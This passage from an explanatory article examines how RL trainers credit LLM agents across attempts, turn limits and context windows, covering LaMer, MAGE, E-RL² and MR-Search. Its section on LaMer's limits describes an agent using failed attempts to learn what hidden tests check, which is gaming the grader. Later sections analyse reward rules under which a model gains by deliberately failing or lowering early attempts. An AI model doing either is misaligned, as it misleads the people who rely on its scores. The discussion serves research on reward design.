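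Finally, the reward depends only on the state of the code at the end. A rollout is therefore most similar to trials in which the trainer leaves the early episodes out of the objective. Experiments are needed to test whether a model learns something different when real resets separate its attempts, and Jiang and colleagues ran one with linked attempts at the same task.

### What training leaves uncredited

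Suppose the agent finds out that the tests need a special option and writes this in a notes file for whoever works on the repository next. If it rereads the file eighty commands later and avoids a mistake, the note has helped it get the reward, and training reinforces writing such notes. If it never rereads the file, the note doesn't affect the reward, because the trainer deletes the sandbox and the tests don't depend on the file even if it is in the submitted patch.

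Such a habit can survive training. A note that has no effect on the outcome appears in passing and failing rollouts alike, so its expected advantage is zero, and a model that learned note-taking from human-written text could keep taking notes. The only disadvantage is that notes use up tokens and turns, which matters most when the rollout is close to its limit. The incentive changes if the trainer keeps files after the rollout ends and rewards the model that wrote them for how useful they are later.

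The same applies to information about the repository. Reading code unrelated to the present bug may help with the next bug in the same project, but the return for that reading includes no reward from the later rollout. Some knowledge does carry over through the weights. If using the special option helped a rollout pass, the update makes the model more likely to use it in a similar situation. Later rollouts benefit, although training never credits an earlier action with their success.

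### When the rollout hits its limit

Some rollouts end before the agent submits its work. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a method for building repair tasks on a large scale, limits training rollouts to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens. When a rollout hits such a limit, what the model learns depends on how the trainer scores the unfinished work.

The simplest way to handle a rollout that runs out of turns is to score it as a failure. The Qwen team goes further and lowers the reward of any rollout that exceeds the maximum number of turns. Suppose the agent in the invoice example has just seen its second test run fail and has one turn left. It has identified the cause by elimination and already applied the remaining fix. If it runs the tests again, it can't submit and gets no reward, but if it submits untested, it gets a reward of 1. Scoring an overrun as a failure therefore rewards reading sparingly, committing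 early and, near the end, submitting a guess. It doesn't reward progress that someone else could continue, because a rollout that stops one edit short of the solution gets the same reward as one that achieved nothing.

An advantage of this rule is that it matches common evaluations. For one coding benchmark, the research organization Epoch AI counts timeouts and context-window failures as failed attempts but excludes infrastructure errors. During training, the GLM-5 team similarly excludes rollouts whose sandbox crashed. If more than half of the rollouts in a group remain valid, the team repeats valid ones to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the group.

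Other trainers exclude overruns from training. The configuration in rLLM's *deep swe*, a documentation page for a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, masks rollouts that exceed the length limit or time out. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes unfinished rollouts. Suppose three of ten rollouts pass, three submit a wrong patch and four overrun. If overruns count as failures, the mean reward is 0.3 and all seven unsuccessful rollouts have an advantage of −0.3. If the trainer drops the overruns from the group, the mean reward is 0.5, the wrong patches have an advantage of −0.5, and the overruns have no effect on the weights. Training then penalizes submitting a wrong patch but not failing to finish. This fits Golubev and colleagues' warning that discarding overlong rollouts can make looping more common.

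*LexiHorizon* (2026), on training search agents, describes a system that instead restarts a rollout when it grows too long. The agent returns to its initial context with no memory of its earlier work, and the update uses only the steps after the last restart. *KLong* deals with tasks that can take about 12 hours by stopping rollouts after a fixed time, such as two hours, and having a judge score them. This rewards work that scores well at the cutoff, regardless of what it would have led to by the end of the task.

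A trainer with a critic can also use a method from classical reinforcement learning. *rl-triton* (2026), on a software library for computing credit, distinguishes termination, where an episode ends naturally, from truncation, where it stops early but could have continued. In both cases, rewards from the next episode do not flow back across the boundary, but after a truncation the trainer adds a forecast of what the unfinished episode would still have earned. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a small grid with two goals of different value. With the forecast, the agent learned always to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

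For a coding agent, such a forecast would give a promising but unfinished rollout credit for its likely success, so the model would have less incentive to finish quickly. That is sensible if the limit exists only to save computing time during training. If the agent will face the same limit in use, the limit is a real ending, and the forecast credits the model with rewards it could never collect. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a related method that predicts a rollout's final outcome from its first part, so the trainer can stop the rollout early and use the predicted reward in place of the real one. Compaction instead lets the work continue past the end of the context window.

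## LaMer: three linked attempts at the same task

In standard training, a coding agent is never told its reward, and its failed edits stay in the sandbox until it removes them. LaMer, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, changes both. It gives a language model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model is told that it failed and starts again from the original state with a record of what it has tried.

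### How a trial runs

One of the test environments is MineSweeper on a 6×6 grid with three hidden mines. The agent opens one cell per turn, and a safe cell shows how many of its neighbours hold mines. Opening a mine ends the attempt, and opening every safe cell solves the board.

Suppose the agent opens a mine on its fourth turn. In a different prompt, the trainer then shows the model its moves and the final board, tells it that it did not complete the task, and asks for a reflection that covers its mistakes and a concise new plan. The trainer covers the same board again and includes the first attempt and the reflection in the prompt for the second attempt. If that attempt also fails, the model writes another reflection and makes a third attempt. The trial ends at the first success or after the third attempt, and the next trial starts with an empty record.

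The text in the context takes the place of RL²'s hidden state. It never includes the reward as a number, but the model gets a second attempt only after a failure, and the reflection prompt includes an explicit statement that the model failed.

### The return

An action's return has one part from its own attempt and one part from the attempts that follow:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \underbrace{\sum_{l \ge t} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,l-t}\, r_l^{(n)}}_{\text{this attempt}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}}_{\text{later attempts}}$$

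n is the number of the current attempt, N is that of the last, and g₀ is the discounted reward of a later attempt, counted from its first step. The cross-episode discount γ_traj applies once per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length. RL² applies a single discount at every step, so a long first episode reduces the weight of all the rewards after it.

This example counts a success as 1 (the actual reward is 10) and ignores γ_step to keep the numbers simple. With γ_traj at 0.6, the actions of a failed first attempt have a return of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds, 0.36 if only the third does, and 0 if all three fail. A failed attempt can therefore receive positive credit. Suppose a trainer runs eight trials on one board, of which two succeed at the first attempt, three at the second, one at the third and two never. The mean return of the first attempts is 0.52, so a first failure has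 an advantage of +0.08 if the second attempt succeeds and −0.52 if all three attempts fail. If the trainer scored each first attempt only on its own result, the mean would be 0.25 and all six failures would have the same advantage, −0.25.

Jiang and colleagues also train the reflections, using the reward that the model earns in the attempts after them. Training therefore makes a reflection more likely when the attempts after it succeed, even if its reasoning is wrong. In one published MineSweeper example, the trained agent's reflection recommends a cell, claiming that it touches no open cell, and then names an open cell right next to it.

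Because a trial stops at the first success, this return is quite different from the one in RL². An RL² agent that finds the target in its first episode walks there again in the second and collects the reward again. A LaMer trial can earn no more than the reward for one successful attempt, and what the model learned about the task has no further value after that success. Linking the attempts can therefore help the model only by turning a failure into a later success.

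### Two policies

Suppose policy A always takes the most promising line and succeeds with probability 0.5 on each attempt, whatever happened before. Policy B uses its first attempt partly to gather information, and succeeds with probability 0.3 on that attempt and 0.9 on every later one.

Training on single attempts prefers A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. In a trial of up to three attempts, A reaches the second attempt half the time and the third a quarter of the time, while B reaches them 70% and 7% of the time. Their expected returns are

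$$G_A = 0.5 + 0.25\,\gamma_{\text{traj}} + 0.125\,\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2$$

$$G_B = 0.3 + 0.63\,\gamma_{\text{traj}} + 0.063\,\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2$$

| γ_traj | Policy A | Policy B | Policy that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.631 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.695 | 0.701 | B, barely |
| 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.918 | B |

The preference changes at a γ_traj of about 0.58. It would change at about 0.37 if the trial always ran for three attempts and rewarded every success, as in RL², because B could then use its information twice. Stopping at the first success therefore makes exploration harder to justify, so a trainer who wants exploration has to discount later attempts less.

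With γ_traj at 0, the return is the chance of solving the task on the first attempt, known as pass@1. With γ_traj at 1, it is the chance of solving the task within three attempts, pass@3, which is 0.875 for A and 0.993 for B. A value in between rewards solving the task within three attempts, with a larger reward for solving it sooner.

### The comparison with single attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Besides MineSweeper, they used three environments:

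- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The boards were 6×6 with two boxes.
- Webshop, a simulated online store in which the agent must buy an item that matches a description, such as slip-resistant men's loafers in a given colour and size for under 70 dollars.
- ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

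The strongest baseline was GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), a variant of GRPO. It also compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state, so actions within one rollout can receive different credit. LaMer uses GiGPO for its own updates, so the comparison mostly varies the structure of the attempts. For each task, the baseline ran 24 separate attempts, and LaMer ran eight trials of up to three attempts each. Since a trial stops at a success, LaMer never had more attempts to learn from than the baseline. Both used the same network, learning rates and batch sizes.

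These are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Environment | Training | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

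The baseline hardly benefits from retries. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of solving any MineSweeper board, three attempts would solve about 89% of boards. The baseline solved 55%, so it must have either solved a board the first time or failed in much the same way again. Of the boards it failed at first, it solved only about 6% on the second attempt, whereas the LaMer model solved about 40% of its own first failures.

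Jiang and colleagues measured the diversity of attempts, and the results fit this explanation. They sampled several attempts per task, grouped the identical ones and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is higher when attempts differ more. The untrained model had the highest entropy, followed by the LaMer model and then the model trained on single attempts. Diversity alone is of little use, though, since the untrained model solved far fewer tasks.

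The baseline in this table had no record of its earlier attempts, so part of LaMer's lead could come from having a memory at test time. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues gave the baseline the same record of attempts and reflections. Its pass@3 rose to 47.9 on Sokoban and 60.4 on MineSweeper but fell to 74.0 on Webshop. LaMer remained ahead by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, respectively. Most of the lead therefore comes from training on linked attempts, and a model not trained to use such a record gains little from one.

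### The lower first attempts

On MineSweeper, the LaMer model's success rate is 7.9 points lower than the baseline's on the first attempt but 19.3 points higher within three attempts. On Webshop, it is 5.6 points lower on the first attempt and 13.9 points higher within three. The baseline is the better choice in both environments when only one attempt is allowed.

The two models compare much as policies A and B do. With the table's scores in the return formula, which adds up discounted attempts, LaMer's trial return is higher than the baseline's when γ_traj is above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and about 0.33 on Webshop, even though LaMer's first attempt is weaker.

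The model may have learned to sacrifice its first attempt for information, and differences between the environments offer some support for this. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden fact, and the first-attempt score is no lower than the baseline's. MineSweeper and Webshop both have hidden information that an attempt can uncover, and in both the first-attempt score is lower than the baseline's. MineSweeper also has the largest improvement from the first attempt to the third, 30.3 points compared with 13.5 on Sokoban.

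But LaMer's first attempts may be weaker simply because the model practised them less. Its training used eight trials per task, against 24 single attempts for the baseline, so it included only a third as many first attempts. The rest of its experience consisted of second and third attempts, which begin with a longer prompt and include only tasks the model has just failed.

Results with a second model complicate both explanations. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two environments with Llama-3.1-8B, where LaMer's first attempts beat the baseline's by 47.7 to 39.1 on MineSweeper and 17.6 to 5.9 on Sokoban. On MineSweeper the lead then grew to 65.6 against 42.2. On Sokoban, LaMer reached only 20.3 after three attempts, so little of its advantage came from learning between attempts. It is unclear why training on linked attempts helped first attempts this much. The training may have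 kept the model from settling early on a single way of playing, which would fit the entropy measurement.

A cleaner test of whether credit across attempts matters is to keep the memory and the repeated attempts but give each attempt its own return. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, ran this test in their own system, which measures later attempts differently. The model still improved from attempt to attempt, but its final average scores were lower than under their full method. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) reports that performance on web-search questions dropped substantially with the cross-episode discount set to zero. Both results suggest that the shared return matters in systems related, but not identical, to LaMer.

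### How much later attempts should count

Jiang and colleagues also trained models with different values of γ_traj. On Sokoban and Webshop, an intermediate value such as 0.6 gave the best results. On MineSweeper a value of about 0.9 did better.

The LaMer paper evaluates models by pass@3, which equals the return when γ_traj is 1. In two of the three environments, however, training with γ_traj further from 1 gave a higher pass@3 than training with values close to 1.

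Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a balance between immediate and long-term rewards, and say that MineSweeper benefits from a higher γ_traj because it requires strategic exploration. Noise probably plays a part too, because much of what happens in a second attempt is unrelated to any particular move in the first, and a higher γ_traj adds more of that variation to the first attempt's return. The extra noise is worth accepting when early moves strongly affect later success, as in MineSweeper, where an agent that has opened a mine knows one cell to avoid in the next attempt.

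Norman and Clune's point that exploring helps only once a model can act on what it finds may apply here too. A lower γ_traj pushes the model to become good at the task itself, which it needs in order to use anything it learns. Policy B would score lower than A at every value of γ_traj if B's later attempts succeeded with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9.

### What the model should remember

By default, the context of a later attempt contains the full record of earlier attempts and the reflections on them. Jiang and colleagues tried each part alone, and the pass@3 scores were:

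| Kept between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Keeping only the reflections worked best in all three environments, although they contain less information than the full record. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short text gives more focused guidance. On Sokoban, the model that kept only the earlier attempts did worse with three tries than the baseline did with one (34.8 against 41.6). A long list of moves that ended in a stuck box apparently distracted the four-billion-parameter model more than it helped.

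The first two rows show that having the model write down what went wrong adds 21.6 points on Sokoban, 11.0 on MineSweeper and 3.5 on Webshop. Here too, the gain may come as much from the training as from the text. The trainer rewards a reflection according to later success, so the model is trained directly to write useful ones. Moves also receive credit for later success, but the record of them is only a by-product of playing. A much larger model might make better use of the raw record.

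The main results used both kinds of memory, so they understate what LaMer can do with reflections alone. Shorter prompts also take less compute to process. For any system deciding how much of a finished attempt to keep, the result is evidence for keeping a summary shaped by training rather than a complete transcript.

### Harder boards and unfamiliar chores

Jiang and colleagues tested the trained models on Sokoban boards with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines than in training. Both models did worse as the difficulty rose, but LaMer kept its lead, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 points on the hardest MineSweeper setting.

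For ALFWorld, they trained on four kinds of chore and held back two: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and putting away two objects instead of one. The success rates in percent were:

| Chore | In training? | Prompting only | Single-attempt training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine in light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
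| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick two and place | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

LaMer leads by 22.9 and 14.2 points on the two unfamiliar chores, a good result but weaker evidence of general adaptability than it first seems. Its lead is about as large (22.3 points) on cleaning, which was in the training set, so the method's advantage is not specific to new kinds of task. The new chores also closely resemble the old ones. Cooling an object is much like heating one, and moving two objects repeats the task of moving one, so the model had to adapt to a new combination of familiar steps. These chores therefore do not test the limit that Alver and Precup describe for RL², which concerns tasks outside the training range.

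### Re-runs by other groups

Two other groups have trained LaMer as a baseline for their own methods, with less favourable results. Yang and colleagues used the same Qwen3-4B model and let it reason at length before acting. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the success rates in percent for LaMer and then for GiGPO. The original experiment's figures are pass@3 scores, and those from Yang and colleagues are for the final attempt.

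| Experiment | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 55.9 / 44.1 | 74.4 / 55.1 | 89.1 / 75.2 | by chore, above |
| Yang and colleagues | 68.8 / 71.9 | – | 70.3 / 79.7 | 89.8 / 88.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14.3 / 21.9 | 33.3 / 41.1 | 61.7 / 72.8 | 82.3 / 90.8 |

LaMer scores lower than the method it was meant to improve on in six of these seven new comparisons, but this is less decisive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues took their GiGPO figures from earlier publications and ran only LaMer themselves, so the two results may differ for reasons other than the method. Their table gives one success rate per environment, so it doesn't show whether a model starts low and catches up. Yang and colleagues' scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test set of 128 tasks. If so, the Sokoban gap is only four puzzles, though the Webshop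 gap of twelve tasks is harder to dismiss. Both groups were also presenting a competing method, so they had little reason to spend effort tuning LaMer.

On Webshop, the original LaMer model improved by 21.3 points between its first and third attempts, but Yang and colleagues report a change of only about 0.8 points when they put a LaMer-style return into their own system. They call this kind of return inconsistent. In two games against an opponent, LaMer did better than GiGPO at tic-tac-toe (60.2 against 41.4) and worse at a simplified form of poker.

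Response length is one difference in set-up that may matter. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens per response on Sokoban, up from 1,024, and their GiGPO baseline solved 71.9% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% in the original experiments. A model that reasons longer before each move can avoid some mistakes. It then has fewer failures to learn from, so a method that relies on learning from failures helps less. If this explanation is right, LaMer's benefit should depend more on the kind of task than on the model. It should shrink where careful thought can replace a failed attempt and persist where the model lacks hidden information, such as the position of a mine.

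### Cost and scale

LaMer's main practical drawback is slower training. A trainer can run 24 independent attempts in parallel, but the attempts within a LaMer trial have to run one after another, because each begins with the record of the last. Jiang and colleagues found that training took about twice as long as with the baseline for the same number of attempts. They expect better scheduling to reduce the training time.

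The experiments use models with four to eight billion parameters on small grids, a simulated shop and short household chores. Three attempts at these tasks, with their reflections, fit into one context. A coding rollout can run to more than a hundred turns, so a second attempt that starts with the full record of the first could run out of context before doing any work. The memory experiment suggests keeping only the reflection, but results on Sokoban don't show whether a paragraph is enough to pass on what an agent learned about a large repository.

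Linking attempts also requires that the task can be reset and that the agent is told whether it succeeded. A MineSweeper board is easy to reset, but a real shopper who receives the wrong loafers has already paid for them. In software repair, a fresh sandbox provides the reset. But telling the agent that its patch failed gives it information from the tests that the Qwen team withholds, and an agent with three attempts could use the first two to find out what the tests check. Whether that counts as exploration or as gaming the grader depends on whether the agent will get the same feedback when deployed. In all of the LaMer environments, the success condition is also the real goal, so the experiments could not distinguish exploration from gaming the grader.

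## MAGE, MR-Search and E-RL²: which attempts count towards the reward

Jiang and colleagues end a LaMer trial at the first success and discount later attempts. Other trainers keep much the same memory between attempts but score the attempts differently. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of three attempts at one task, the return of the first attempt's actions is a weighted sum:

$$G_1 = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3$$

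The weight w₁ sets the price of failing at first, and w₂ and w₃ set the value of whatever the failure taught the model.

### E-RL²: practice without a score

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) modifies RL² by splitting each trial into exploratory episodes followed by scored ones. During the exploratory episodes the network still receives every reward as an input, so it can learn which actions are rewarded, but the trainer sets those rewards to zero when computing returns. An action in an exploratory episode therefore earns credit only through the scored episodes that follow.

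In a two-pull trial of the two-arm bandit, RL² training narrowly favours the known arm. If only the second pull counts, training favours trying the unknown arm first, which gives an expected reward of 0.76 against 0.6. Exploring is the right choice if the first pull is really practice, but the wrong one if its result affects somebody.

Leaving out the first reward also weakens the early incentive against exploring that Norman and Clune identified, but does not remove it. In a trial of three pulls, exploring is worthwhile if the agent acts correctly on what it finds at least about 69% of the time, compared with 88% under RL². An untrained network still does so less often than that.

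Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² on Krazy World, a family of grid worlds with eight types of square. Some squares give a reward of 1, some kill the agent, and some open only with a key. Colours and controls can change from one world to the next, so the agent has to work out the rules each time. They evaluated it on 64 worlds not used in training, giving it three exploratory episodes and scoring the fourth and fifth. E-RL² reached the highest final score, although its results varied widely early in training. RL² did poorly, and they saw its agent find one rewarding square and then stop exploring. E-RL² also solved many 20×20 mazes, while RL² solved only a few.

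This scoring favors E-RL² because it ignores the same episodes that E-RL² ignores in training, whereas RL² is trained to maximize reward over all five episodes. RL² still fails by its own objective when it stops at one reward, because a better map would have raised its later scores too. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that E-RL² makes rewards sparser by zeroing some of them, so the method is worthwhile mainly when an easy immediate reward would otherwise keep the agent from exploring.

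### MAGE: rewarding improvement

MAGE, the system of Yang and colleagues, gives a language model three attempts with written reflections between them. Each attempt earns its improvement on the one before:

$$d_n = r_n - r_{n-1}, \qquad r_0 = 0$$

Added up without a discount, the intermediate rewards cancel:

$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) = r_3$$

The improvements add up to the reward of the last attempt, regardless of the earlier rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the final episode's reward as their objective and write that their policy has no incentive to maximize reward in the first two episodes.

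That holds only if the cross-episode discount γ is 1. With a smaller γ, the terms no longer cancel completely:

$$d_1 + \gamma d_2 + \gamma^2 d_3 = (1-\gamma)\,r_1 + \gamma(1-\gamma)\,r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3$$

Yang and colleagues trained with γ at 0.6, which gives the three attempts weights of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36, so the first attempt counts for more than the last. With γ at 0.9, the weights would be 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81, which is much closer to the stated aim.

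Their printed formula for the return complicates this further. Leaving aside the discount within an episode, it reads

$$G_n = d_n + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{m-n} G_m$$

LaMer's formula has each later attempt's own reward in the place of the last term. Here the term is the later attempt's full return, which already contains the attempts after it. With three attempts,

$$G_1 = d_1 + \gamma(d_2 + \gamma d_3) + \gamma^2 d_3 = d_1 + \gamma d_2 + 2\gamma^2 d_3$$

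The third improvement enters the first attempt's return by two routes, so it counts twice. In longer trials, the fourth improvement would count four times. At a γ of 0.6, the weights on the three rewards become 0.40, −0.12 and 0.72, so a success on the second attempt lowers the first attempt's return. Even at a γ of 1, the sum would be 2r₃ − r₂ instead of r₃. This may be only a slip in the notation, since Yang and colleagues adapted the formula from LaMer's and built their code on LaMer's code. Whether or not it is a slip, a success on the first attempt keeps a weight of 0.40 at a γ of 0.6.

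Subtracting the previous attempt's reward changes little for actions in later attempts. For example, r₂ is already fixed when the third attempt starts, so the available actions rank the same under r₃ − r₂ as under r₃. But the subtraction can add noise when the trainer compares third attempts that followed different second attempts.

### What an early failure costs

The table gives the first attempt's return for three sequences of outcomes, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure. (MAGE's actual rewards are 10 and −10, which leaves the order within each column unchanged.)

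| Outcomes | Plain sum | Last attempt only | Improvement, γ = 1 | Improvement, γ = 0.6 | Improvement, γ = 0.6, formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0-1-1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0-0-1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Under a plain sum, each early failure lowers the return by one point. Under the last-attempt rule and the undiscounted improvement rule, early failures don't lower it. With γ at 0.6, the improvement rule gives the same values as LaMer's discounted return would for these sequences, so the two rules are equivalent for a model that keeps succeeding after its first success. They differ when a model succeeds and then fails, because MAGE subtracts part of the reward, while a LaMer trial would have ended at the first success.

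Counting only the last attempt towards the reward encourages exploration, because the agent loses no reward by using earlier attempts to gather information. Policy B from the LaMer comparison succeeds with probability 0.3 on its first attempt and 0.9 afterwards, while policy A succeeds with probability 0.5 on every attempt. Under this rule, B earns 0.9 and A earns 0.5. Even a small gain in the final attempt's chance of success would justify failing every earlier attempt.

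Suppose a policy C succeeds with probability 0.9 on each of the three attempts. C is more useful than B, and summing over the attempts reflects this, giving C 2.7 and B 2.1. The last-attempt rule gives both 0.9, so it provides no direct incentive to move from B to C during training. It encourages early success only indirectly, because a model that has solved a task can repeat the solution on later attempts. Someone who uses only the first answer gets no benefit from the other two.

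Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, describe something close to this indifference in practice. Their model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, and then settles on a final answer. An objective based only on final correctness gives the same reward to a model that keeps a correct answer and one that drops it and finds it again. They report that training for accuracy alone increasingly produced the second pattern. Their rule gives 1 for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct final answer, and doubles the final reward if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Being right twice and recovering from a double error therefore both receive 2, not counting a smaller reward for judging the objection correctly, so a model gains nothing by starting with an error.

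An improvement rule that gave no credit for the first attempt would favour failing it. If the return were only r₂ − r₁, two successes would earn 0 and a failure followed by a success would earn 1. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that a model could exploit such a rule by deliberately lowering its first score. MAGE avoids this by measuring the first attempt's improvement from zero, so the first success earns a reward.

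Cho and colleagues restore only part of the reward for the first attempt. Their return for two attempts at a program is γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁), with γ at 0.5, which simplifies to r₂ − 0.5r₁. Two perfect programs get a return of 0.5, and a failure followed by a perfect program gets 1. They present the rule as protection for the first response, but on its own it still gives a higher return for a worse first program if the second is equally good. Small models hardly revise, which may protect the first response in practice. When their 1.5-billion-parameter model's second answer was wrong, it was a near copy of the first 93% of the time. A model that copies itself gets a higher return by writing a better first program, because the second improves with it.

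The effect of a bonus also depends on which actions it counts towards. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt's ordinary reward, with α ideally above 1. If the bonus counts only towards the second attempt's actions, it is harmless because r₁ is already fixed. If it also counts towards the first attempt's actions, their total reward is (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so an α above 1 penalizes success on the first attempt.

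### MAGE against a pool of opponents

Yang and colleagues kept LaMer's base model and number of attempts per task. Besides Sokoban, Webshop and ALFWorld, they used two games, Kuhn Poker and tic-tac-toe, in which the model faces one opponent for a whole trial. The model isn't told which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to infer this from earlier games and its own reflections. In Kuhn Poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, the opponents were conservative, aggressive or intermediate players. In tic-tac-toe, they were random players, players with preferred patterns, or players that use Monte Carlo tree search, which picks a move by simulating many continuations.

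Averaging rewards across opponents of different strength distorts the advantage. Suppose a model wins 90% of its games against a random player and 10% against the tree search. A win over the random player then has an advantage of +0.5 relative to the pooled average of 50%, but only +0.1 relative to games with the same opponent. Yang and colleagues therefore normalize advantages separately for each opponent. When comparison groups mixed opponents, success at tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

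These are their main results, in percent:

| Method | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn Poker | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reflections | 24.2 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 3.9 |
| GiGPO, single attempts | 41.4 | 65.6 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

Kuhn Poker shows little difference between the methods because the untrained model came within one percentage point of the theoretical ceiling, which Yang and colleagues give as 65.6%. Tic-tac-toe is more informative. Against a stronger tree search than any used in training, where a win is almost impossible, MAGE's draw rate rose from 81.2% in the first game to 100% in the last. A model trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better against the weaker search but took longer to reach 100% against the stronger one.

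The 100% on Webshop needs more caution. Yang and colleagues label the scores as final-episode performance, but they define success rate as pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and they call the ALFWorld figure a pass@10. This score can't fall as attempts are added, and repetition alone can raise it. MAGE solved 66.4% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt and 100% by the fifth, but five independent attempts at 66.4% would solve 99.6% of tasks at least once. The rise therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model learned from its failures, though it does show that MAGE's retries were far more productive than the baselines'. Pass@k also gives full credit to a model that succeeds early and fails on the last attempt, which is the attempt MAGE's stated objective is about.

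MAGE scored 40.6% on its first Sokoban attempt and 77.3% on its last. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that their objective encourages probing over cautious play. The low first score could also come from less practice at first attempts, as with LaMer, and is not evidence that the model fails on purpose. When they replaced rewards for improvement with LaMer-style cumulative rewards, the ALFWorld score fell by only 1.6 points, but Webshop scores stopped improving between attempts.

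### MR-Search: every answer counts

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* presents MR-Search, which answers factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. After the model searches and gives an answer, it receives a prompt to reflect, search further and answer again. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the last answer was right, and a correct answer doesn't end the trial, so the model must judge for itself whether to keep its answer during both training and use.

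The trainer scores every answer and sets γ to 1, which gives the plain sum from the table. A correct first answer that stays correct through two reflections earns 3. Before summing, the trainer subtracts the average reward of the other trials at the same position from each reward. Suppose five trials on one question score 1-1-1, 0-1-1, 0-0-1, 0-0-0 and 0-0-0. In the second trial, the differences are −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to an advantage of +1.0 for the failed first attempt. With γ at 0, its advantage would be −0.25. The first attempt in the first trial gets +2.25, so training still clearly rewards an early success more.

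With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search averaged 46.0% on seven question sets, against 42.1% for Search-R1, which trains on the final answer of single attempts. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 41.4% and 34.7%. Setting γ to 0 in the larger model, so that attempts got no credit for later answers, reduced its average to 43.8%. Search-R1 scored 43.5% in the same comparison, so by that measure nearly all of MR-Search's gain came from this credit and little from the reflections themselves.

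MR-Search also tested a variant in which the trainer ignored the rewards of the first two attempts and counted those of the last two, as in E-RL². Scores fell on all seven question sets, by 1.7 points on average, but rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a separate synthetic set whose questions need longer searches. The gain is small, about 27 questions in a test set of roughly 1,400, but its direction makes sense. When one or two searches can answer a question, there is little to explore, so ignoring early rewards mostly discards useful feedback.

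Another variant changed where an attempt ended rather than how much it counted. The model gave a provisional answer after every search, and the trainer scored each answer as if it ended a small episode. This variant did better than Search-R1 on six of the eight datasets and worse on HotpotQA and Musique, where answers depend on combining several facts. One search often doesn't give the model enough information to answer such questions, so the extra scores may have penalized necessary intermediate steps.

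## Composer and CompactionRL: one reward across several context windows

LaMer, MAGE and MR-Search link several short attempts at one task. A single attempt at a large coding task can be too long for one context window. In standard training, such a rollout ends when the window is full, and the trainer either counts it as a failure or discards it. Compaction lets the rollout continue in a new window, and several developers now use it during training so that the reward at the end of a task also applies to the model's work in earlier windows.

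### When the window fills up

Suppose the repair agent has a window of 80,000 tokens. With compaction, a training rollout runs as follows.

1. The agent works as usual until less than about 10,000 tokens of space remain.
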